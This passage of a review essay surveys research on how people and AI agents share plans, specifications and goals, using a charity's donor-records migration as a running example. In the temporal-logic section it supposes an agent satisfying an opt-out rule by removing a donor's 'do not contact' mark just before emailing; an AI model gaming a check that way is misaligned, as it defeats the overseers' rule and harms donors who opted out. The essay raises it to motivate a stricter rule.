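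A computer can run this check quickly, as often as the charity likes, and get a definite answer. But if a married couple share an email address and have separate records, and only the wife has opted out, the test can pass while she still gets the email. Her number isn't in the queue, but the message to her husband arrives in their shared inbox. Tests also express matters of taste poorly, such as whether a letter sounds grateful. *Waypoint* (2026), a system for reviewing coding agents' plans, therefore separates tests that the agent can run from criteria that need a human decision.

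Tests can also help people discover what they meant. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that uses tests in this way. When a user asks for code, a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It scores each test by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group by the number in the larger one. If two programs pass and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, the score is 0, because a user who approves the test has ruled nothing out. TiCoder then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer.

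*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", which doesn't specify whether an item that appears twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the result. The user can settle this by rejecting a single example, without having to anticipate the problem.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each had to pick the correct program out of five, or say that none was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder, and 84% of the time when it first asked them to mark two tests as pass or fail. They rated the mental effort at 45 out of 100 without TiCoder and 28 with it. In another version, users had to supply the correct output themselves, and they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

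The study probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose tasks for which the tests would expose at least one faulty program, so people who answered correctly had fewer programs left to choose from, and even a guess was more likely to be right. If a user misjudges a test, TiCoder discards every correct program. In one task, the program had to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had suggested it.

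### Temporal logic

The test checks the queue only at the moment when someone runs it. To state a rule for every moment, the charity could use *linear temporal logic*, a notation for how true-or-false statements change over time. For any one donor, let *m* mean "this donor is marked 'do not contact'" and *e* mean "the charity is emailing this donor". The rule is then:

**G (m → ¬e)**

G stands for "globally" and means that whatever is in the brackets holds at every moment. The arrow → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The whole formula means that at every moment, if the donor is marked, the charity is not emailing that donor. The charity needs a copy for each of its 12,000 donors, which software can easily produce.

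This version has a loophole, because an agent could satisfy it by removing the mark just before sending the email. A stricter version needs a third statement, *c*, meaning "this donor has agreed to hear from the charity again":

**G (m → ((¬e U c) ∨ G ¬e))**

U means "until": the statement on its left must hold until the one on its right becomes true, which must eventually happen. ∨ means "or". So once a donor is marked, either the charity sends nothing until the donor agrees, or it never sends anything. Removing the mark no longer helps the agent. Without the part after ∨, the formula would require every marked donor to eventually agree.

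A program called a *model checker* can use such formulas to look for problems before they happen. It works through the possible sequences of events in a model of a plan and reports any that break a rule. If the model of the charity's five-step plan allowed donors to opt out on any day, the checker would find the problem of the donor who opts out on Tuesday before anyone had sent an email. It would still miss a donor who opted out by phone if nobody recorded the call, because *m* would be false and the formula would permit the email. Linear temporal logic also treats every statement as either true or false, so it can't express an aim such as "as few duplicates as possible".

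People don't have to write the formulas themselves. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) asked 24 people, over half of whom had a computing qualification, to improve a computer's plans for a team of surveillance drones. In each of six tasks, participants learned something that the planning software could not represent. In one task, fog covered two squares of the map, and photographs taken there would probably fail. Participants wrote down in English what they would tell the software. This was before language models could translate such instructions into temporal logic, and the researchers did it by hand.

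Singh and colleagues scored each plan by its expected return, the points it would earn on average for reaching its goals, minus a point for each action. The participants' instructions raised this score by an average of 10.2% over the original plans, though the new plans still scored 8.2% below the best possible ones. Only 9 of the 144 sets of instructions failed to improve the plan. The experiment shows that people had useful knowledge that could be conveyed to the software in logic, but not that logic was the best way to convey it, because the original plans didn't use the new information.

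Most participants stated what they wanted rather than each move the drones should make, so the software could find its own route. In the fog task, many people planned to send a drone around the fog and then three squares on to its next stop. But they had only told the software where not to take the photograph, so it used a different square, one move from the next stop. In another task, the drones did things participants hadn't intended, and the software's plans scored lower than the participants' own. Singh and colleagues believe participants could have corrected their instructions if they had seen the results.

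Language models can now translate people's requests into formal rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people without training use a model checker for everyday planning, such as cooking a dinner or organising a week. GPT-4 picks out the rules in a user's request and translates them into temporal logic, then back into English for the user to confirm. The user sets how strict each rule is with a slider. The model checker then tests GPT-4's plan against the rules and reports any the plan breaks, and GPT-4 tries again, up to three times in all.

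Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions of it. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When Lee and colleagues removed the step in which users confirm the rules, five of the twelve gave up within two attempts because the rules were wrong. The results are encouraging, but the study measured only people's opinions of the plans and did not check whether the plans were right.

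Four users also said they didn't know what a given percentage on the sliders did. A lower setting makes the checker less likely to include the rule in a check. One participant compromised by setting the slider to 70% for a rule about escorting hospital patients. If the charity did the same with its rule on marked donors, the checker might sometimes leave that rule out.

Language models often translate written requirements into formal logic correctly, but not reliably. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software projects five times. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time. But for a rule that allowed manual control of a system except under two conditions, only 17% of the models' translations were right, and four of the six models failed all five times.

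The charity's rule could easily take the same form: "Staff may email donors, except those marked 'do not contact'." Let *m* mean "this donor is marked" and *p* mean "staff may email this donor". The mistake that Newcomb and Ochoa describe would produce G (¬m → p), which lets staff email any donor who isn't marked. This looks right but puts no limit on emails to marked donors, because an "if … then" statement restricts nothing when its "if" part is false. The charity needs G (m → ¬p). Stronger models released by the same company since GPT 5.2 may make this mistake less often, but a charity worker would find it hard to spot.

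### What people can read and what machines can verify

Researchers often describe formal rules as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then tested it with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team, and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed that the team would win. They chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time.

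Most of their mistakes were the dangerous kind, accepting rules that allowed the team to lose. They tended to accept rules in general, so they did well when the rules were sound. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers who work with temporal logic make errors similar to those of learners.

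Putting the rules into words didn't solve the problem. Siu and colleagues showed each participant some sets of rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. People evidently struggled to work out what the rules would allow, as well as to read the symbols. This is a problem for systems like VeriPlan, which rely on users to approve an English version of each rule. The English can also be right when the formula is wrong. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a robot that cleans until it finishes or its battery dies, but the formula has a stray "not", so it allows the robot to stop whenever its battery is not dead.

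Concrete examples may work better than translations. TiCoder's users did well when they had to judge a single case, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) recommends showing examples to subject experts to find errors in a formal specification. The charity's software could show the database officer an invented donor who ticked the box in 2019, gave £50 last week and is on Thursday's list. The officer could say whether that donor should be on the list without knowing any logic. But ten examples would test the rule in only ten situations, and a person or program has to find the situations that matter.

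The charity therefore has good reason to keep its rule in two forms: a sentence that states the rule and the reason for it, which people can discuss, and a test or formula that software can enforce. No software can prove that the two mean the same thing, because the sentence has no exact meaning to compare with the formula. If they differ, staff will have to decide which one counts, and a donor who complains will almost certainly have the sentence in mind.

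## Does reviewing and editing an AI's plan improve the result?

The shared plan that users of AI agents see most often is a list of steps, which many agents show before they start work. This is meant to let the user catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. In several experiments, people who could edit the plan got results about as good, on average, as people who couldn't, because editing improved the results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

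### How plan modes work

In a plan mode, an agent can read the user's files but can't change them. It studies them, asks about anything that seems unclear and writes a list of steps. The user can accept the list, ask for changes or drop it, and the agent starts work only when the user tells it to. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan modes of four coding tools (Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline) as of June 2026. All four followed this pattern and updated the status of each step as the agent worked. VS Code and Cursor also kept the plan on display, while Claude Code and Cline did not. None of the four let users rewrite a step directly in the displayed plan, or run the first few steps and then stop.

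If the charity used a plan mode for its donor records, the agent would look through the old database, perhaps ask whether to transfer the records of donors who have died, and then propose its steps. The manager could approve the steps or tell the agent to search the notes field for refusals as well.

In plan mode, the manager answers questions, reads a plan and changes it. Any of these steps might improve the result, and an experiment that only compares plan mode with no plan mode can't show which one did. An agent may also work better simply because it has written a plan, even if nobody reads it. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence of this from coding.

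### What to compare the result with

A manager who corrects the agent's plan might get a better import than the staff would have produced by hand, but a worse one than the agent would have produced alone. Experiments on people working with AI have often found this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 studies, mostly of older, non-generative AI. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did better than people or AI alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

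Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 their review covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on much less evidence because only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, but the earlier review found a difference in the same direction from almost entirely different studies. Results were also better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A plan that assigns each part to one of them could encourage this, though other features of those experiments may explain the better results.

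A good test of plan editing therefore needs a group in which the agent carries out its own plan untouched.

### Editing plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) included such a group. Its results come from 248 people recruited online, who each did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

Half the participants could edit the agent's plan before work began, by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Half could supervise the work, seeing each action before the agent took it and approving, correcting or replacing it. This gave four groups of about 60 people. One could do both, one could only edit the plan, one could only supervise, and one could do neither, so the agent carried out its own plan.

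The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent had written a good plan and three for which its plan was flawed. This table shows the percentage of attempts that ended with a correct result.

| Task | The agent's plan | Neither | Edited the plan | Supervised the work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay off a credit card | Doesn't look up the full card number | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
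| Book a TV repair | Ends with a step the agent has no tool for | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book return flights | Good | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

On average, the groups did about equally well, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The individual tasks are more informative.

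In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The software turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. Since the agent had put both trades in one step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. People who only supervised the work couldn't fix this, because by then they had no way to add the missing step. Editing the plan helped, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it got the right result, even though they only had to split one step in two.

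The alarm task shows the opposite. The agent's plan was right, and its success rate fell from 95% when it worked alone to 75% when people could edit the plan but not supervise the work.

In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent that, while supervising the agent's work raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

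He and colleagues also rated every plan from 1 to 5. The average was 3.8 for the agent's own plans, and 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could edit them. This comparison is somewhat biased against editing, because the three good plans already had the top rating and couldn't improve. But editing didn't reliably improve the flawed plans either. The currency plan's rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, depending on the group, while the rating of the TV repair plan, which needed only one deletion, fell from 3.0 to 2.7 or 2.9.

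Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added and split steps combined. They also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating than people who left the plan alone did.

### Why people trusted the wrong plans

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct result. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time.

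People trusted most of the agent's plans, whether good or flawed, rather than guessing. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of people judged the good plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly. Half of the plans were good, so someone who trusted all of them would have scored exactly 50%.

He et al. expected people who edited plans to become more critical of them. The
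people who edited became less confident in the plans, but no better at telling which ones were wrong.

The flawed plans looked careful because they had numbered steps and sub-steps and mentioned most of what the user had asked for. The obvious check is whether each item in the request appears in the plan, and the currency plan passes it because it includes both buying euros and selling dollars. To see the problem, a reader had to remember from the tutorial that the agent would take only one action per step. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

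However, the measure was sometimes too strict. The credit card plan counted as flawed because it lacked a step to find the full card number, yet the agent completed that task 78% of the time without help. People who trusted the plan to work were therefore marked wrong, even though it usually did. When people judged the finished work instead of the plan, about 65% of their judgements were correct, and again neither editing nor supervising made a significant difference.

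A smaller experiment suggests that helping to revise a plan may even make people too trusting. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 30 people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the plans from GPT-4o were wrong. In one version, people chose one of two steps and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that point. They then judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 for people who had only read the plan. Their trust was 4.45 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.85. With so few participants, neither difference was significant.

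Explanations seemed to work better, raising the average to 1.76. But the explanations included an explicit verdict on whether the plan was right, and people saw it before deciding whether to accept the plan, so the mistakes they still made are more surprising than the improvement.

### How much an old model limits the finding

The success rates in He and colleagues' experiment are very weak evidence about current agents because the experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. The model failed about a third of the time even with a top-rated plan, often because it chose the wrong details or couldn't produce a valid action. A current agent can take several actions to complete one step, so it would probably make both currency trades even if nobody split the step.

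The participants also matter, because they were paid online workers doing invented errands, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such workers tend to benefit less from AI than other participants. Someone booking their own trip to Japan would probably notice that the plan left out Mount Fuji.

The tendency to trust a tidy plan is less likely to have disappeared, because it comes from the readers. A better model will write fewer wrong plans, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, since they will be just as tidy and their mistakes less obvious. As more plans start out right, a larger share of edits will resemble those in the alarm task, where editing could only make the plan worse. This would fit the 2024 review, in which people made results worse when the AI was better at the task than they were. However, this is a prediction,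 and nobody has repeated the experiment with a current model to check it.

### Was it the questions or the plan?

Kumar and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tasks that depended on what the user wanted. They built a plan mode for an AI agent in Microsoft Excel and tested the agent with and without it. Each of 24 spreadsheet users did two tasks, one with plan mode and one without. Some made a personal budget and a weekly schedule, and others searched large tables for their next holiday and a film to watch.

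In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit, reorder or delete these steps in a pane above the chat, and could run the plan up to any step.

The finished workbooks were similar with and without plan mode. Budgets made with plan mode had a median of 9 features, such as a comparison of planned and actual spending, and those made without it had a median of 10.5. People were satisfied with 22 of the 24 workbooks they made with plan mode and 23 of the 24 they made without it. The researchers counted what the workbooks contained, but didn't check whether the formulas were right or whether anyone still used their budget a month later.

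The main difference was when people said what they wanted.

| | With plan mode | Without plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements per task | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Share of all requirements that came after the agent had edited the workbook | 14% | 41% |
| Text the agent produced, in tokens (pieces of words) | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Time per task, in minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower token use to less rework. Some of it may come from smaller workbooks, since the median budget had 4.5 tables with plan mode and 10.5 without. Users spent an average of 1.6 minutes more on each task with plan mode.

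Users seem to have stated far more new requirements in response to the agent's questions than in response to its plan. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 37% of their new requirements came from those answers. Only 7% came after they had seen the plan. Just 10 of the 24 users changed the first plan, and only 2 did so by editing it in the pane. Without plan mode, the agent asked almost no questions, which is consistent with research showing that models rarely seek clarification. Much of the benefit of plan mode may therefore come from making the agent ask questions.

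The plan may still have been useful. If a user skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and put it in the plan, where the user could see it. Writing the plan may also have helped the agent organise its work. The experiment had no group that got the questions without the plan, so its results don't separate the plan's effect from that of the questions.

Fourteen of the 24 people praised being able to edit the plan, though at least 12 of those 14 never did so. Kumar and colleagues argue that such a feature is worth having because it gives people a sense of control. That may be a good reason to include it in a product, but the feature can't improve the budgets of people who don't use it.

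Participants preferred plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, though mostly when they were building something from scratch. The nine who gave the most requirements at the start enjoyed the plain agent more. The preference is hard to interpret because only the plan mode tutorial included a tour of the controls. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature.

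The first row of the table shows that the questions didn't uncover more requirements. People apparently gave early answers to questions they would otherwise have settled after seeing a draft. That saves some rework at most on a budget, but it could matter far more to the charity, because an email sent to a marked donor can't be taken back. Questions and plans ought to be most valuable when a late correction is useless, but none of the experiments used such a task.

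### Editing while the work goes on

Some systems let people change the plan during the work, because neither the user nor the agent knows at the start what they will find.

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested this with 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. Each of them used three systems, all built on GPT-4 Turbo:

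- a chat, in which people could correct the AI only by sending another message;
- a system that set out its assumptions about the data, its plan and its code, and let people edit each of them;
- a system that worked one step at a time, and let people edit the assumptions and the code at each step.

The researchers designed the six tasks so that the AI would fail without help. In one task, the AI had to list the most popular dramas with only one genre, but it counted "Unknown" as a genre. The researchers ran every task ten times on each system, and the AI never completed one correctly without help.

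With a person involved, 101 of 108 attempts succeeded, though the experimenter gave hints when people declared a task finished too early. People needed fewer hints with the editable plan (10) and the step-by-step system (8) than with the chat (13), but the difference was not significant. The average time was about 9 minutes with the chat, 11 with the editable plan and 10 with the step-by-step system, and this difference was not significant either.

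People felt more in control with the two editable systems and found it easier to check the work. One participant spotted the "Unknown" genre in a column summary and corrected the assumption straight away. Another said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas in the chat they accepted whatever the AI assumed. But people avoided some edits because changing an early step made the system redo everything after it and discard their later corrections.

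Here, the AI did far better with people's corrections than it did alone, but how people passed on those corrections made little or no difference. The improvement seems to have come from having a competent person look at the data, and a chat message was enough to tell the AI what they had found.

*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2026) went further and let people take over parts of the plan. Cocoa works inside a document where a scientist keeps notes on a project. The agent proposes steps for answering a question, such as how other researchers have collected user feedback. The scientist can edit each step or assign it to either the agent or themselves. The agent pauses when it reaches one of the scientist's steps. The scientist can also correct the output of a step, for instance by adding a paper the agent missed, before the next step uses it.

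Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat on questions from their own projects. Both used the same agent, built on GPT-4o. The researchers found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower than the chat. The median rating for usefulness was 3.5 for both. With Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, about a third, which is a lot more than Excel users did. They spent 34% of the session just reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat.

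The participating researchers often changed the plan in response to a result. One reran a search to cover the journals and conferences they preferred, then revised the later steps to suit what turned up. Seven of the researchers later used Cocoa for a week and began to keep more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and reading papers closely. One kept the step about a project's main innovation because they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

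Vaccaro and colleagues found this kind of division of labour in the more successful experiments. Nobody outside the project assessed the researchers' results, so it is unclear whether Cocoa improved their work or only made it more pleasant.

### When is a plan worth editing?

None of these experiments combined a recent model, participants' own work and an independent assessment of the result. But together they suggest that editing a plan helps when it has a visible flaw and the user has information the agent lacks.

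The comparison between the currency and alarm tasks is the best evidence that editing a plan helps only when the plan has a flaw to fix. People who feel they ought to contribute something will sometimes damage a good plan. Reading a plan is much safer than editing it, and takes only a minute if the reader finds nothing they know to be wrong and leaves it alone.

The most important of these conditions is probably that the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. In He and colleagues' study, the request contained everything the agent needed, so the people who rewrote the alarm plan had no information to add. In Singh and colleagues' drone experiment, participants knew things that the planning software didn't, and nearly all of their instructions improved the plan. The scientists who used Cocoa knew which papers mattered in their field. Similarly, only the charity's database officer knows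 about the refusals in the notes field.

Even so, the officer can only correct what the plan shows. Suppose step 2 is "Remove from the mailing list everyone marked 'do not contact'." The officer agrees and approves it. If the step described the same filter as "Remove from the mailing list everyone whose 'do not contact' box is ticked", the officer would probably see the problem at once. It therefore makes sense to ask an agent for the assumptions behind its plan as well as the steps, and to answer its questions carefully.

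Other mistakes arise only once the agent starts work, like the wrong itinerary in the Japan task, and an agent may also depart from a plan that everyone has approved. If the charity's agent merges a married couple's records and loses the wife's opt-out, editing the plan beforehand would not have revealed the mistake, so the staff will have to find it in the trial import. If they have only an hour, they should probably spend most of it checking those 100 records.

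## Does it help when people and AI tell each other their goals?

People and agents can also share the goals behind a plan. The charity's manager could tell the agent that the records must be ready for a mailing, and the agent could tell the manager what it thinks the manager wants. In experiments, showing goals on a screen has improved how people feel about the work more than it has improved the results.

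### Shared understanding in human teams

Much of the case for sharing goals comes from research on human teams. In 2010 the organisational psychologists Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of team cognition, a broad term that includes shared mental models. Teams with more shared understanding tended to perform better, a relationship the two researchers called strong. It remained after they accounted for how well team members worked together and how motivated the members were.

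But this is a correlation, and teams may share an understanding of their work as a result of being good teams. A capable manager hires capable people and also explains things to them. Teams that succeed tend to stay together, so their members have longer to learn how the others think. The shared understanding may also come from practice or conversation rather than written goals. To show that writing goals down improves work, researchers would have to assign some teams to do it and others not to. The 2022 review of shared mental models couldn't find even the correlation for teams of people and AI.

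### Showing a goal and acting on it

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, ran an experiment in which an AI agent showed people its estimate of their goals. Each of 279 people walked a worker to a numbered station in a simple computer game. An AI "fetcher" had to work out which station the player was heading for, collect the matching tool and bring it there. The pair scored better if they used fewer moves.

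The fetcher learned only from the player's movements. Suppose two stations seem equally likely and the player steps away from one of them. The fetcher cuts that station's probability to a twentieth of its previous value, then rescales both probabilities to add up to 100%. The other station's probability rises from 50% to just over 95%, which is enough for the fetcher to commit to it.

One group of players never saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second group always saw them, and a third could see them by clicking a button. The three groups did not differ significantly in moves, time, mental effort or satisfaction. If the display had no effect on the number of moves, chance alone would produce a larger difference 96.5% of the time.

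Players' written comments were more favourable to the display. Of those who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% said its behaviour confused them. Of those who always saw its beliefs, 49% described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display made the collaboration feel better. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because ChatGPT sorted the comments into themes, which one author then checked, and the satisfaction scores didn't show the same improvement. They do cite two earlier experiments in which people trusted robots or AI agents more when the agents communicated their intentions, but did not perform significantly better.

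An older experiment had a more encouraging result. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked 196 people to clear a screen of five or six small tasks with a virtual robot. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, while others needed both of them at once. Everyone worked with three robots:

- a fixed robot, which kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible;
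- a reactive robot, which made a new plan each time the person reached a task;
- a predictive robot, which made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot had to guess from their movements where they were going, and it was wrong about 27% of the time. Pairs still finished 0.47 seconds sooner on average with it than with the reactive robot, which was 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed one. People also rated the guessing robot 0.91 points higher than the reactive robot on a 7-point scale. The time savings may be larger than usual, because the researchers picked layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently.

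The two experiments varied different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Liu and colleagues varied whether the robot acted on the person's goal, and the robot never displayed anything. In Amitai and colleagues' game, the fetcher acted on its belief in all three groups, and only the display varied. Players could also watch where the fetcher walked, so the display gave them little extra information.

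Likewise, if the charity's agent displays "Goal: get the records ready for the mailing" and then imports the records exactly as it would have done anyway, the message helps only if someone sees that it is wrong and can correct it. Players in the fetcher game could correct a wrong belief only by moving, which they were already doing.

Liu and colleagues also measured what a robot gains from being told a person's goal. For the other half of the participants, the predictive robot was told each destination as soon as the person chose it. It was 0.69 seconds faster than the reactive robot, so guessing gave about two-thirds of the benefit of being told. But it is easy to guess which dot someone is walking towards. The charity's agent can't tell from a request to move 12,000 records that a mailing depends on them, so telling it should help more, though neither game can show how much more.

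### Guidance without a message

An agent can also reveal a goal through its actions. In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) tested this with 100 people in Japan and later excluded three. Each person worked with an agent in a maze to trap one of two moving targets by approaching it from both sides. One target was the better choice, but it was hard to tell which. For example, the nearer target might have an escape route it could reach just in time.

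A supportive agent assumed that the person had already chosen a target and tried to help. An explicit agent told the person which target was best. An implicit agent said nothing but chose a route that made its own target obvious, even if that meant a detour, and expected the person to infer the target and act on it.

People caught the better target significantly more often with either guiding agent, implicit or explicit, than with the supportive agent. The implicit agent did about as well as the explicit one, and people felt they had more initiative with it. They also found the explicit agent harder to work with. Nakahashi and Yamada suspect this was partly because its message gave people more to read.

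This worked because people could watch the agent and it had only a few routes to choose from. The charity's manager could hardly work out an agent's aim from the order in which it exports files. Hints also have a disadvantage that the experiment didn't measure. In the maze, the implicit agent knew the better target and steered people towards it while leaving them with a stronger sense of being in charge. But someone who doesn't realise that an agent is steering them has no reason to object. A written goal may feel bossier, but the manager can read it and disagree.

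### Keeping goals in view

People also lose track of their own goals, especially in a long chat. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program that tracks them. One language model talks to the user while another picks out the user's goals, which can be questions, requests, offers or suggestions, and merges any that overlap. The second model then marks whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal. The user can open an explanation of any mark and see the relevant words highlighted in the reply.

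Twenty people, mostly students, used AI to write an article for two imaginary bosses. One boss wanted informal language, storytelling and rich imagery, and the other wanted formal language, evidence and facts. Ten people used OnGoal, which tracks goals, and ten used a plain version without the tracking. Everyone could see the list of six goals, so the experiment tested the effect of tracking the goals, not of listing them.

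| Average | With tracking | Without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Goals confirmed, by the software's count | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Goals contradicted | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Goals ignored | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Users' rating of whether a reply met a goal (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Effort of reviewing progress (1–5) | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Tracking made reviewing much easier, and people reported less mental demand. The software marked no more goals as met with tracking than without it, but people who could see its marks were more satisfied that their goals had been met. The explanations may have helped them notice things they had missed, as when one participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading one, or they may simply have believed the marks. Users rated the marks' accuracy only 2.9 out of 5, and no editor judged the finished articles, so it's impossible to tell which happened. With ten people in each group, the study could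 also have missed a modest improvement.

People often hold meetings without stating a goal that software could track. In *Are We On Track?*, Chen, Scott and colleagues (2025) studied 12 real meetings at a technology company and found that only 4 had specific goals, though most had some kind of agenda. An agenda lists what to discuss rather than what people want to have achieved by the end. Some regular meetings seemed to need no stated goal because everyone already knew why they were there. In three others, the goal became clear only as people talked.

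The researchers then showed 15 employees recordings of their own meetings, first with one of two AI aids added and later with the other. One aid was a panel that displayed the goals the AI had inferred and linked them to the topics under discussion. The other interrupted if nobody had made the goal clear within five minutes, or if the conversation seemed to have drifted. It asked a question, such as what success would look like, and people could vote on whether to stop and discuss it.

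Eleven of the 15 participants valued the help in clarifying goals. The panel was easy to ignore, while the questions were harder to ignore but sometimes interrupted the discussion or arrived after the group had settled the matter. Six of the 11 employees who weren't managers worried that the AI would expose them for going off topic. Chen and colleagues asked people to imagine how they would react and didn't measure whether any meeting went better, so the study is best read as a guide to what such tools need to get right.

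Six participants initially accepted the goals on the panel as accurate, and found mistakes only when the researchers asked them to look again. The meetings were their own, so they were better placed than anyone to notice the mistakes. If the researchers hadn't asked, the AI's version might well have become the official one.

### Whose goals are they?

AI is good at writing goals that look well thought out. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. About half then wrote three personal goals. The others had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections. Another AI model scored every goal on whether it was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants returned and reported what they had done.

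| | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

Human raters also preferred the form of the AI's goals in a sample of 90, so the quality gap wasn't just due to one model rating another's output too highly. Chi and colleagues argue that people did less because they felt the goals weren't theirs. In their analysis, ownership explained 32% of the effect on action. The sense of ownership fell most among people with little general confidence in their own abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help.

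A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the AI sometimes guessed wrong about what people wanted. The reflection questions deliberately avoided goals, so the AI had to guess from what had happened to people, while those who wrote their own goals could choose anything. Someone who wrote about a divorce might have received three sensible goals about making new friends when they wanted to learn Italian. The low scores for "what I truly want" fit this explanation, and a wrong goal would also feel less like one's own, even if it was well formed. The experiment can't separate the effect of having someone else write the goal from the effect of getting the wrong goal.

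People also couldn't edit or reject the AI's goals, although most real tools would let them. Chi and colleagues suggest that people should write the first draft and let AI improve it, but they didn't test this. They describe a study by Schimpf and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people develop their own goals. The goals got better, but people's commitment to them didn't increase. In another study by Schimpf and colleagues, people with an AI coach made more progress on career goals than people with no support, but no more than people who answered matching questions in a written questionnaire. Much of the benefit may come from having to think about the answers.

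### Goals that arrive unnoticed

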